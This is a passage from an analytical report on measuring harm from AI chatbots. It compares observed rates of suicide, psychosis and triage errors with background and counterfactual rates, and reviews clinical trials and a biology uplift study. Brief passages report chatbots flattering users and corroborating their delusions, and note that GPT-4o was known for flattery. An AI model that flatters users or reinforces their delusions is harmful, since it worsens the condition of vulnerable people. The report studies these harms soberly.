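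Suppose 60 people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome in the year after vaccination, 12 of them in the first 42 days and 48 in the remaining 323 days. The relative incidence is (12 ÷ 42) ÷ (48 ÷ 323) = 1.9. This calculation doesn't require the number of people vaccinated. Anything that stays the same about a person over the year, such as their sex or a chronic illness, can't distort the result, because it is equally present inside and outside the 42-day window.

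*International collaboration to assess the risk of Guillain Barré* used this method on pooled data from several countries and found a relative incidence of 2.42 (95% interval 1.58 to 3.72). In Europe, Romio, Weibel and colleagues (2014) found 1.4 (interval 0.7 to 2.8) in *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*. They wrote that they could rule out more than three extra cases per million people vaccinated, which is far more useful than concluding that the vaccine was harmless because the result wasn't statistically significant.

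A self-controlled case series would be harder to run for chatbots than for vaccines. A vaccination happens on a known date, but people use chatbots for years, so it is unclear when the risk window starts or ends. The method also requires that the event and its early symptoms not affect exposure, but early mania may lead people to chat more.

### Testing again and again

Safety monitors check the numbers as they arrive, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. If a regulator tests each month's new cases separately at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12 = 46% for a product that doesn't increase the risk of harm. Testing the running total reduces the problem, since successive totals share most of their data, but doesn't remove it. The usual solution is to set a stricter threshold in advance. With twelve monthly tests at 0.42% each,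 the risk of a false alarm over the year is about 5%. An AI company that tracked ten kinds of harm for five models would run 600 such tests a year, and should expect 30 false alarms at the 5% level.

Even a single comparison with a background rate can produce a false alarm. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested this method on several databases and vaccines. Without adjustment, it missed fewer than 10% of real effects, but its false-positive rate reached 100% in some scenarios. Adjusting for age and sex, and measuring the background rate from the date of a healthcare visit, cut the false-positive rate to about 50%. Most associations were also exaggerated and unstable in the first months of a vaccination campaign. A high ratio soon after a product's launch should therefore be investigated before anyone claims that the product caused the harm.

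### Altman's 1,500 deaths a week

The best-known calculation of this kind for a chatbot comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s interview on The Tucker Carlson Show* (2025), he took 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, assumed that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, and estimated that 1,500 people a week talk to it and still die by suicide. "They probably talked about it," he added. "We probably didn't save their lives."

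The weekly figure is slightly too high. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, a page by the World Health Organization, puts suicides at more than 720,000 a year, while 15,000 a week would be 780,000. With the WHO's figure, the estimate becomes

720,000 ÷ 52 × 0.10 = 1,385 deaths a week, or 72,000 a year.

This assumes that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, which is doubtful. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives worldwide rates for 2021 of 12.3 per 100,000 for men and 5.6 for women. At those rates, we would expect about 1,890 deaths a week if all 800 million weekly users were men, and about 860 if all were women. Where users live also matters. Scoop's *‘Shift The Narrative’ On Suicide To Prevent Loss Of 720,000 Lives Annually* (2025) gives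 8.9 per 100,000 for the world and 11.5 for Africa. Age would matter as well, and OpenAI has the data to adjust for at least some of these differences.

Altman's estimate shows that more than a thousand ChatGPT users would probably die by suicide every week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The mere fact that someone who died had used ChatGPT is therefore very weak evidence against the chatbot. What ChatGPT wrote to that person may be much stronger evidence.

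We can't tell from the estimate how many of these people discussed suicide with ChatGPT. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reported that as many as 1,500 people a week may be doing so before taking their own lives. That summarizes Altman's remark fairly, but the multiplication doesn't support it. OpenAI later reported explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of weekly users. If people who were about to die were no more likely than others to show such signs, about two of the 1,385 would have done so in their last week (1,385 × 0.0015). The real number is surely well above two, because people close to suicide are much more likely to write about it, but we don't know by how much.

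The estimate is only the expected half of an observed-to-expected ratio, so it doesn't suggest that ChatGPT's effect is zero. To get the other half, someone would have to match ChatGPT accounts with death records and count how many users died. If the count were 80,000 a year instead of the expected 72,000, ChatGPT might be doing harm, or its users might have been at higher risk to begin with. If it were 65,000, ChatGPT might be saving lives, which Altman says he hears about all day.

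### An effect too small to see

During the H1N1 vaccination campaign, Deeks, Lim and colleagues estimated how many cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome to expect by coincidence, and how many extra cases to expect if the vaccine did cause the syndrome (*Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario*, 2011). We can do the same for ChatGPT. If it raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, 720 more people would die each year. That would be a terrible toll, but national statistics would almost certainly not reveal it.

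The worldwide suicide rate has fallen by 35% since 2000, according to IASP. Spread evenly up to 2021, that is about 2% a year, or some 15,000 deaths at today's level. The 720 extra deaths would offset about a twentieth of one year's decline. They are also far fewer than the difference between published estimates of the total. *World Suicide Prevention Day Facts Figures 2025* (IASP, 2025) still gave 703,000 deaths a year, 17,000 fewer than the WHO's current figure.

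In a single country, chance alone could hide the effect. Imagine a country with 5,000 suicides a year where half the people use ChatGPT. A 1% increase among users would add 25 deaths. But even if nothing changed from one year to the next, the total would vary by about 140 in either direction (1.96 × √5,000). ChatGPT would have to raise its users' suicide rate by more than 5% before the extra deaths exceeded that. (The country is invented.)

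Counting deaths among users directly would solve part of this problem. A total of 72,000 would vary by only about 530 by chance, so 720 extra deaths would be detectable. But to attribute them to ChatGPT, researchers would have to know the expected number to within 1%, and even the sex ratio of users is not known precisely enough for that. A flat national suicide rate is therefore compatible with ChatGPT causing or preventing hundreds of deaths a year.

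### Which background rate for psychosis?

For psychosis, even choosing a background rate is difficult. A large meta-analysis of studies from many countries put the incidence of all psychotic disorders at 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years, with an interval of 22.0 to 31.7. Among 800 million people, that makes about 213,000 new cases a year, or 4,100 a week. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Depending on the background figure one picks, ChatGPT's users look extraordinarily ill or unusually healthy:

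| Background figure | Share of people | OpenAI's 0.07% looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New cases in a week | 0.0005% | 137 times as high |
| New cases in a year | 0.027% | 2.6 times as high |
| People with ongoing psychosis, about 1 in 250 | 0.4% | Less than a fifth as high |

None of these comparisons is valid. The first two compare new cases with everyone who shows signs in a given week, including people who have been ill for decades. The third at least compares one prevalence with another, but most people with a psychotic disorder probably don't reveal it to ChatGPT in any given week, and some don't use it at all. In all three, the background figure is based on diagnoses, while OpenAI's is based only on text. OpenAI also counts mania, which often occurs without psychosis.

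Published statistics about chatbots range from OpenAI's 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania to a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* that such figures may reflect different definitions of what counts rather than conflicting measurements of the same thing.

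An average background rate may also be too low for heavy users. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) used a questionnaire to sort 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 by their risk of psychosis. The 28% at elevated risk were no more likely than the others to have tried AI chatbots, but their odds of using them intensively, such as several times a day, were 1.7 to 2.6 times as high.

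Suppose that 20% of the low-risk group and 33% of the high-risk group are heavy users, which gives an odds ratio of 2. (The 20% and the odds ratio are invented, though the odds ratio is within the survey's range.) People at elevated risk would then make up 39% of heavy users and 25% of the rest. Heavy users would probably develop psychosis more often even if chatbots were harmless, and comparing them with the general population would make the difference look like an effect of the chatbot.

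### A survey of 4,156 readers

One can also ask people whether they know anyone who became psychotic because of a chatbot, instead of counting signs in chats. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, did this in 2025 for Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He surveyed his readers without telling them the subject, so that people with a story to tell wouldn't be more likely to respond. The main question was whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends.

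Alexander received 4,156 responses and assumed that each covered 150 people, or 623,400 in total. Respondents reported 77 cases, about one in 8,000 people. Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, Alexander treated this rate as a yearly incidence and rounded it to one in 10,000.

Sixty-six of the descriptions were clear enough to classify:

| Alexander's classification | Cases |
| --- | --- |
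| Psychotic before using the chatbot | 19 |
| Not previously psychotic, but with major risk factors such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factors, developed odd ideas but stayed mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factors, now fully psychotic | 6 |
| Not really psychosis, such as a romance with an AI | 6 |

If only the six people with full psychosis and no known risk factors count, the rate falls to about one in 100,000 a year. With so few cases, chance alone makes this estimate compatible with any rate from about one in 240,000 to one in 41,000.

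Readers might be bad at keeping track of 150 people, so Alexander also asked how many of the people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael. Their answers gave rates of 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, surprisingly close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%.

This is a clever check, but it mainly tests the denominator. People know which of their colleagues are called Michael, but they may not notice for months that one is delusional. Alexander acknowledges this and describes the result as the incidence of psychosis severe enough for friends to notice. Friends who have read about AI psychosis may also blame the chatbot for an ordinary psychotic episode, which would inflate the estimate. Alexander's readers also use AI more than most people and are richer and better educated, and he could not tell which way this would bias the result. He offers the number only as a rough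 order of magnitude, which seems right.

Among 623,400 people, about 166 would develop a psychotic disorder in a year at the pooled rate. If half of them used chatbots (an invented share), 83 chatbot users would become psychotic that year by coincidence, which is more than the total number of cases in the survey. The reported cases weren't necessarily coincidences, since respondents presumably had some reason to connect them with AI. But a chatbot user becoming psychotic isn't surprising enough to need a special explanation.

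Even if chatbots caused every case under the strict definition, the incidence of psychosis would rise only from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000. The uncertainty in the background rate is several times larger than this increase, so official statistics could easily miss it.

### Two searches of hospital records

Hospital records have the advantage that professionals made the diagnoses. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes in detail Aarhus University's search of Danish psychiatric notes. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports an American counterpart from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

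| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients in the denominator | Nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Search | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings | AI-related keywords, then only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder |
| Patients left after the search | 126 | 73 |
| Cases | 38 with any apparent harm, 11 of them with delusions | 28 whose psychosis a chatbot seems to have worsened |
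| Share of all patients | 0.07% for any harm, 0.02% for delusions | 0.013% |

The Danish rate is five times as high as the American one, mostly because it includes other harms, such as eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. For delusions alone, the two rates are close. Both are probably too low, because staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots.

The harm rate depends heavily on the denominator. Among the 126 Danish patients whose notes mentioned chatbots, 30% seemed to have come to harm. That figure is probably too high, since a nurse is more likely to record that a chatbot confirmed a patient's delusion than that it helped with an everyday task. At Vanderbilt, the denominator includes everyone who received mental health care, most of whom presumably didn't have psychosis. If 5% of them did (an invented share), the rate among patients with psychosis would be 0.26%, twenty times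 the published rate.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's weekly shares for psychosis and mania. This argument is weak because their figure covers more than three years, while OpenAI's figures cover a single week and include symptoms from any cause. The similarity could be a coincidence.

The study is more informative about who the patients were. Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients whose notes mentioned only harmless uses of AI. The researchers suggest that people in early psychosis may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but psychiatrists tend to ask more questions when someone becomes psychotic for the first time, so they may have learned more about these patients' chatbot use.

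A first episode also doesn't mean that the patient was previously healthy. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. The researchers classified only three (11%) as previously healthy people whose symptoms were set off by the chatbot. The share was almost the same in Alexander's survey, where six of the 60 people with psychotic or odd beliefs (10%) had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic. In most of the other patients, the chatbot seems to have amplified symptoms that were already present or developing.

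Bergson and colleagues also point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But 57% of the study period came after that release, so 16 cases would be expected if they had been spread evenly over time. The actual number was 1.5 times that, which is easy to explain without blaming GPT-4o, because ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users during those years and doctors became more alert to the problem. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't establish causation.

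Neither study can show how often chatbot users become psychotic, because neither counted how many patients used chatbots. A better study would follow a large group of people for years, recording their chatbot use before anyone became ill. A 2026 psychiatric case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, still listed such population studies among the field's needs.

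### A rise that began before chatbots

Psychosis was already becoming more common among young people, so a further rise over the next few years would not by itself show that chatbots were causing it. In Ontario, a study followed more than 12 million people, and 152,587 were diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. The yearly incidence among those aged 14 to 20 rose by 60%, from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000, according to the University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis*. HealthDay's *Incidence of Psychotic Disorders Higher in More Recent Birth Cohorts* (2026) dates that increase to between 1997 and 2023 and adds that the rate was stable or fell among people aged 21 to 50.

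ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it was available for only about one of those 26 years. Daniel Myran, who led the study, doesn't know what caused the rise. In Pharmacy Times (2026), he called substance use, including cannabis, a leading possibility. Better diagnosis may also explain part of it. Finland saw a similar rise earlier. *A comparison of the cumulative incidence and early risk factors* found that 1.01% of people born in northern Finland in 1966 had a diagnosis of psychosis by the age of 27, compared with 1.90% of those born in 1986, who turned 27 in 2013.

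An analyst who used Ontario's 1997 rate as the background for teenagers in 2023 would get an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.6 even if chatbots had no effect. The most recent rate, 99.7 per 100,000 in 2023, is a better baseline but still leaves out the trend. The rate rose by an average of 1.8% a year, and if that continued, it would reach about 105 per 100,000 in 2026. Someone who compared those two rates would find a 5% rise since ChatGPT took off, but the earlier trend alone would account for it. The rate would have to climb clearly above the trend to suggest an effect of chatbots, and Alexander's strict estimate of one case per 100,000 is only about half of a typical year's increase.

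### Believers in a divine chatbot

Some people have come to believe that a chatbot is God. Whether this is alarming depends partly on the reference class. In an online debate, one writer estimated that 18 million people worldwide, or about one person in 444, are prone to religious delusions because of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. If a billion people use chatbots every week, about 2.25 million of them would be prone to such delusions at that rate. The writer guessed that 10,000 people believe in a divine chatbot, or one user in 100,000, and concluded that this was not surprising.

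Another participant replied that most of the people in these stories aren't acutely psychotic. Their reasoning has deteriorated, perhaps only on one subject, so the rate of psychosis is the wrong comparison. This is a good objection, but it makes the expected number of cases harder to estimate, because nobody has a background rate for people who reason badly about one subject.

Choosing a narrower class, such as people who believe that a machine is God, would nearly guarantee a large excess. Hardly anyone believed this before chatbots, so almost all 10,000 cases would count as excess. But the themes of delusions come from the surrounding culture, and a person who now worships a chatbot might otherwise have heard God's voice on the radio. The broad class would instead hide real harm, because even thousands of delusions caused by chatbots would look negligible next to 2.25 million people.

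The total number of new religious delusions should differ depending on whether chatbots cause delusions or only give them a new theme. At the pooled incidence, a billion users would develop about 266,000 new psychotic disorders a year. Suppose a quarter of these, or 66,500, involved religious delusions, and that 10,000 people a year came to believe in a divine chatbot (the yearly figure of 10,000 is invented). If chatbots only supply a new theme, there will still be about 66,500 new religious delusions a year, 10,000 of them about chatbots. If chatbots cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, the total will rise to 76,500. Researchers should therefore count new religious delusions of every kind, using the same method before and after chatbots became popular.

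## Comparing with what people would have done without the AI

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at midnight would have done something else if chatbots didn't exist. They might have gone to bed, searched the web or called an ambulance, and whether the chatbot helped or harmed them depends on which. The net harm of a system is the difference between what happens to people who have it and what would have happened to the same people without it:

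net harm = harm with the system − harm without it

The counterfactual baseline is the harm that would occur without the AI system. If less harm occurs with the system than without it, the system prevents more harm than it causes. Nobody can observe the baseline directly, because the same person can't both use the system and not use it. Researchers usually give the system to a random half of a group, estimate the baseline from the other half, and compare the two.

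"Without the system" can mean at least four things:

| Alternative | What the comparison tells us | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | Whether the AI is better than nothing | Some users would have found help |
| An older tool, such as web search | Whether the AI adds anything to what people already had | Search engines now include AI answers |
| A human professional | Whether the AI could take over the job | Many users can't reach a professional when they need one |
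| The same product with an available fix | How much of the harm the company could have avoided | The fix may cause problems of its own |

Two findings cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026) provide some evidence of what people with health questions would have done without a chatbot. In a poll, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. In a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night. Most doctors' offices are closed then, so the immediate alternative was probably often a web search or nothing.

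### An invented chatbot

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of urgent health cases, and clinicians do so in 1%. Of the chatbot's users, 60% would otherwise have asked nobody, and 5% of those would have come to harm. The other 40% would have seen a clinician. To keep the example simple, dangerous advice always leads to harm. (All these inputs are invented, and the arithmetic in this section is this report's own unless a source is named.) The counterfactual baseline is

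0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 1% = 3.4%

so the chatbot's 2% is better on average. But it is worse for the people who would have seen a clinician:

| Without the chatbot, they would have | Cases | Harmed without it | Harmed with it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked nobody | 60,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 fewer |
| Seen a clinician | 40,000 | 400 | 800 | 400 more |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,400 | 2,000 | 1,400 fewer |

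Whether the chatbot reduces harm depends on who uses it. If 25% of users would have asked nobody, the baseline harm rate is 2% (0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1%), the same as the chatbot's. In a country where only 10% would have asked nobody, the baseline is 1.4%, and the same chatbot causes more harm than it prevents.

Suppose the company knows of a fix that would cut dangerous advice to 0.5%. Harm would fall from 2,000 cases to 500, and even the people who would have seen a clinician would be better off with the chatbot. So 1,500 of the current 2,000 cases are avoidable, even though the chatbot is already safer than what people had before.

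A company could also try to protect the 40% by having the chatbot refer people to a clinician whenever it is unsure. This works only if the chatbot is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots judged how urgent 112 written psychiatric cases were and rated their own confidence. They rated it high 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 answers that underestimated an emergency.

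### AI that advises clinicians

Some of the best evidence on real patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports a trial there of AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a red warning if it finds a serious problem. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. The trial covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of those visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

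The tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. Together with the relative reduction, this implies that the share of visits in which raters found a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. That is a useful improvement, but it still leaves errors in about half of visits.

It is less clear whether patients got better. Eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. How patients feel about their care can also be misleading. Patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted. OpenAI funded the study, and OpenAI staff co-wrote it.

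The tool also ran silently for the clinicians who couldn't see its warnings, so the researchers knew what it would have flagged. In three safety incidents in that group, one of them a death, it had produced red warnings that might have prevented the mistake. But a patient also died in the group whose clinicians could see the warnings, after several red warnings that the clinician may not have seen. Running a system silently shows what it would have advised, but not whether anyone would have acted on it.

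*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial of nearly the same tool that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

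The direction probably changed because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the other. The adjusted figure is therefore more trustworthy, but it doesn't establish a benefit, because Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. As in the earlier study, the AI group had better notes and treatment plans, so fewer errors in notes and plans may mean only slightly fewer sick patients.

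NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, called the tool safe in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), but the evidence for this is limited. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or went to hospital, a result compatible with the AI lowering the odds of these outcomes by 70% or raising them by 94%, or with any effect in between. The researchers warn against treating this as proof of equal safety, and estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

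Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings from GPT-4o as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them, so bad advice wasn't the main obstacle. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a newer model would probably give better advice, but that may change little unless clinicians also act on more of the warnings.

### Chatbots that advise the public

People who ask a chatbot for medical advice have to describe their symptoms and judge the answer without a clinician's help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group used GPT-4o, another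 used Llama 3 and a third used Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. A company that tested only the model would have wrongly concluded that using it was far better than a web search.

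One reason is that people left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of it. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) concludes that chatbots need to get much better at asking questions.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of people with real symptoms, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a chatbot. The four versions that drew out more information were, on average, about 28% more accurate than the version that let users lead the conversation. Across 517 cases, the chatbot's lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations (odds ratio 2.56). But those clinicians couldn't examine the patient or ask their own questions,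 as they could in an ordinary appointment. Every participant used the AI, so the study also can't show whether they were better off than they would have been without it.

How much a user already knows may also matter. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with AI chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students are better able than most patients to notice which details matter and which suggestions make no sense.

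One alarming figure on health chatbots has no human baseline. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's health chatbot underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is 33 of 64 answers, all about variants of four written cases.

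They gave the basic version of those four cases to six other models. With the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers. When patients' messages were in everyday language and the models could answer freely, the rate was 50%. But in all of those answers, the models advised the patient to get care the same day instead of going to the emergency department immediately. The rate therefore depends heavily on the format and on whether same-day care counts as soon enough.

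OpenAI made a similar objection to the original study. According to Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research firm, a spokesperson said the study didn't reflect typical use, in which people can answer follow-up questions. That's fair, but real conversations could also go worse than the test, since patients leave out details that a written case includes.

Even if we measured the chatbot's errors perfectly, we wouldn't know how many of these patients would have stayed at home without it. In the British experiment, people without AI also tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. Advisory Board quotes John Mafi, a physician at UCLA Health, who rightly says that such tools need a controlled trial to make sure that "the benefits outweigh the harms".

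Results for newer models are mixed. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 19%, and the cases differed from those behind the earlier 51.6% result, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much chatbots have improved.

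*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) compared chatbots with an older tool, the online symptom checker of Britain's National Health Service. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies in the test, while the symptom checker missed one. A chatbot that misses none of five emergencies could still have a true miss rate of up to 45%.

The three models in the British experiment are badly out of date, so its results don't show that today's chatbots are no better than a web search. Still, those models could already name a relevant condition in almost every scenario. The conversation has to improve, and Google's results suggest that a better interview can help a lot even with an older model.

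### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the difference AI makes when someone uses it to hurt other people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines it as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". Few experiments can measure this harm directly, so researchers usually measure skills an attacker would need.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 76 people who had only the internet, five (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The other 77 also had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and four of them (5.2%) completed the core tasks.

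This is weak evidence that AI made no difference. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. These models probably helped novices a little and were unlikely to have helped them enormously.

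This result is probably more out of date than any other in this section. Participants struggled partly because the models often produced incorrect genetic sequences, and better models make that mistake less often. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Some of the difficulty may remain with newer models, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things by hand. But the upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models of mid-2025, not those of late 2026.

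The baseline is changing too. To create a group without AI, the researchers had to block even the AI summaries in search engines. Outside a laboratory, someone who can't use one company's model can often use another's. A company could therefore argue that its own net harm is close to zero, because its users would have gone to a rival. Suppose three equally risky chatbots together harm 300 people who would have been fine in a world without chatbots. If removing any one of them would just send its users to the other two, each company's net harm is zero, but the total is still 300. (The numbers are invented.)

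### What an average comparison misses

A trial counts only the outcomes its designers thought of, and AI can fail in ways that people don't. In the British experiment, a chatbot recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number. A list of common medical errors wouldn't include that. A chatbot can also discuss a delusion with someone for ten hours, which has no equivalent in a doctor's appointment, so comparing errors per consultation would leave this harm out.

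AI failures are also more likely to affect many people in the same way. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the original prompt, the models underestimated the emergency in 8 of 12 answers to one asthma case (two answers per model) and made no such mistake in 36 answers to the other three cases. The average rate was 17%, but a patient with that kind of asthma attack would face a 67% risk of bad advice, and using a different company's chatbot might not help.

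A second opinion is usually more useful from a person than from a copy of the same model, although clinicians share some blind spots too. If two clinicians each miss 1% of emergencies independently, they will both miss only 1 in 10,000. If a chatbot always misses the same 2%, asking it again won't catch them. Real chatbots fall between these two extremes. In the British experiment, two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

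Shared flaws can make even a large trial misleading. In an invented example, a chatbot gets an update every year, and nine versions out of ten give dangerous advice in 1% of urgent cases, while the tenth does so in 11%. The long-run average is 2%, but a trial of one of the nine good versions would find 1%, however many patients took part. With ten million urgent cases a year, the bad version would give dangerous advice 1.1 million times instead of 100,000. On the other hand, a company that finds a shared flaw can fix it for everyone at once, which is impossible with thousands of clinicians.

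Many people also use chatbots before seeing a clinician, not instead. In the invented example, suppose that 30,000 of the 40,000 people who would have seen a clinician still see one, and that the clinician corrects any mistake by the chatbot. Harm in this group would then be 30,000 × 1% + 10,000 × 2% = 500 cases instead of 800, only 100 more than without the chatbot. But the number could be much higher if the chatbot's reassurance delays their appointments. To estimate the harm, researchers have to record what people do after the chat.

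Finally, the 400 additional people harmed in the example are not the people who benefit, and the net figure of 1,400 fewer cases doesn't show them. The split is even greater in the laboratory, where the novice gains the skill and everyone else bears the risk. A health chatbot company could reveal such differences by asking a random sample of users, before the first answer, what they would do without the chatbot. It could then contact them a week later, as Penda did with its patients, and publish the results separately for each group.

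### Comparison with the previous model

Companies often compare a new model with the one it replaces. For example, OpenAI claimed that its October 2025 update reduced substandard responses by 65% to 80% relative to the 15 August version of GPT-5.

The previous model is a convenient baseline because the company can use the same definitions and detectors for both models and doesn't have to find out what users would otherwise have done. This makes it good for checking whether an update increased or reduced harm, but weak for judging safety, because a large improvement on a bad model can still leave an unacceptable level of harm.

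The size of the improvement also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the August version met the company's standards 27% of the time and the October version 92%, so failures fell by 89%, from 73 to 8 per 100. When clinicians compared the October version with the older GPT-4o on such conversations, they found only 39% fewer undesired responses. The graders and methods differed, so this doesn't prove that the August version was worse than GPT-4o. But suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4o had failed 10 times per 1,000 conversations, the August version 20 times and the October version 6 times. OpenAI could then truthfully have announced either a 40% reduction from GPT-4o or a 70% reduction from the August version.

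The same figure can be used to estimate the harm caused by delaying an update. If an update removes 65% of bad responses, then releasing it as soon as it was ready would have prevented about two-thirds of the bad responses users received while they waited for it. Some delay is reasonable, since a company has to test the update first. Outsiders could judge whether the delay was too long only if OpenAI published both versions' failure rates in ordinary use and the date it had a working fix.

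## Choosing which comparison should decide the response

A company or regulator with several baselines to choose from has to decide which one should govern its response, ideally before it knows the result. Safety engineers have three well-known rules for judging a new risk. One compares it with the system already in use, another with the death rate people already face, and another with the cost of reducing it. (The arithmetic in this section is own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

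### GAMAB, MEM and ALARP

French railway engineers use GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "at least as good overall":

risk of the new system ≤ risk of the existing system

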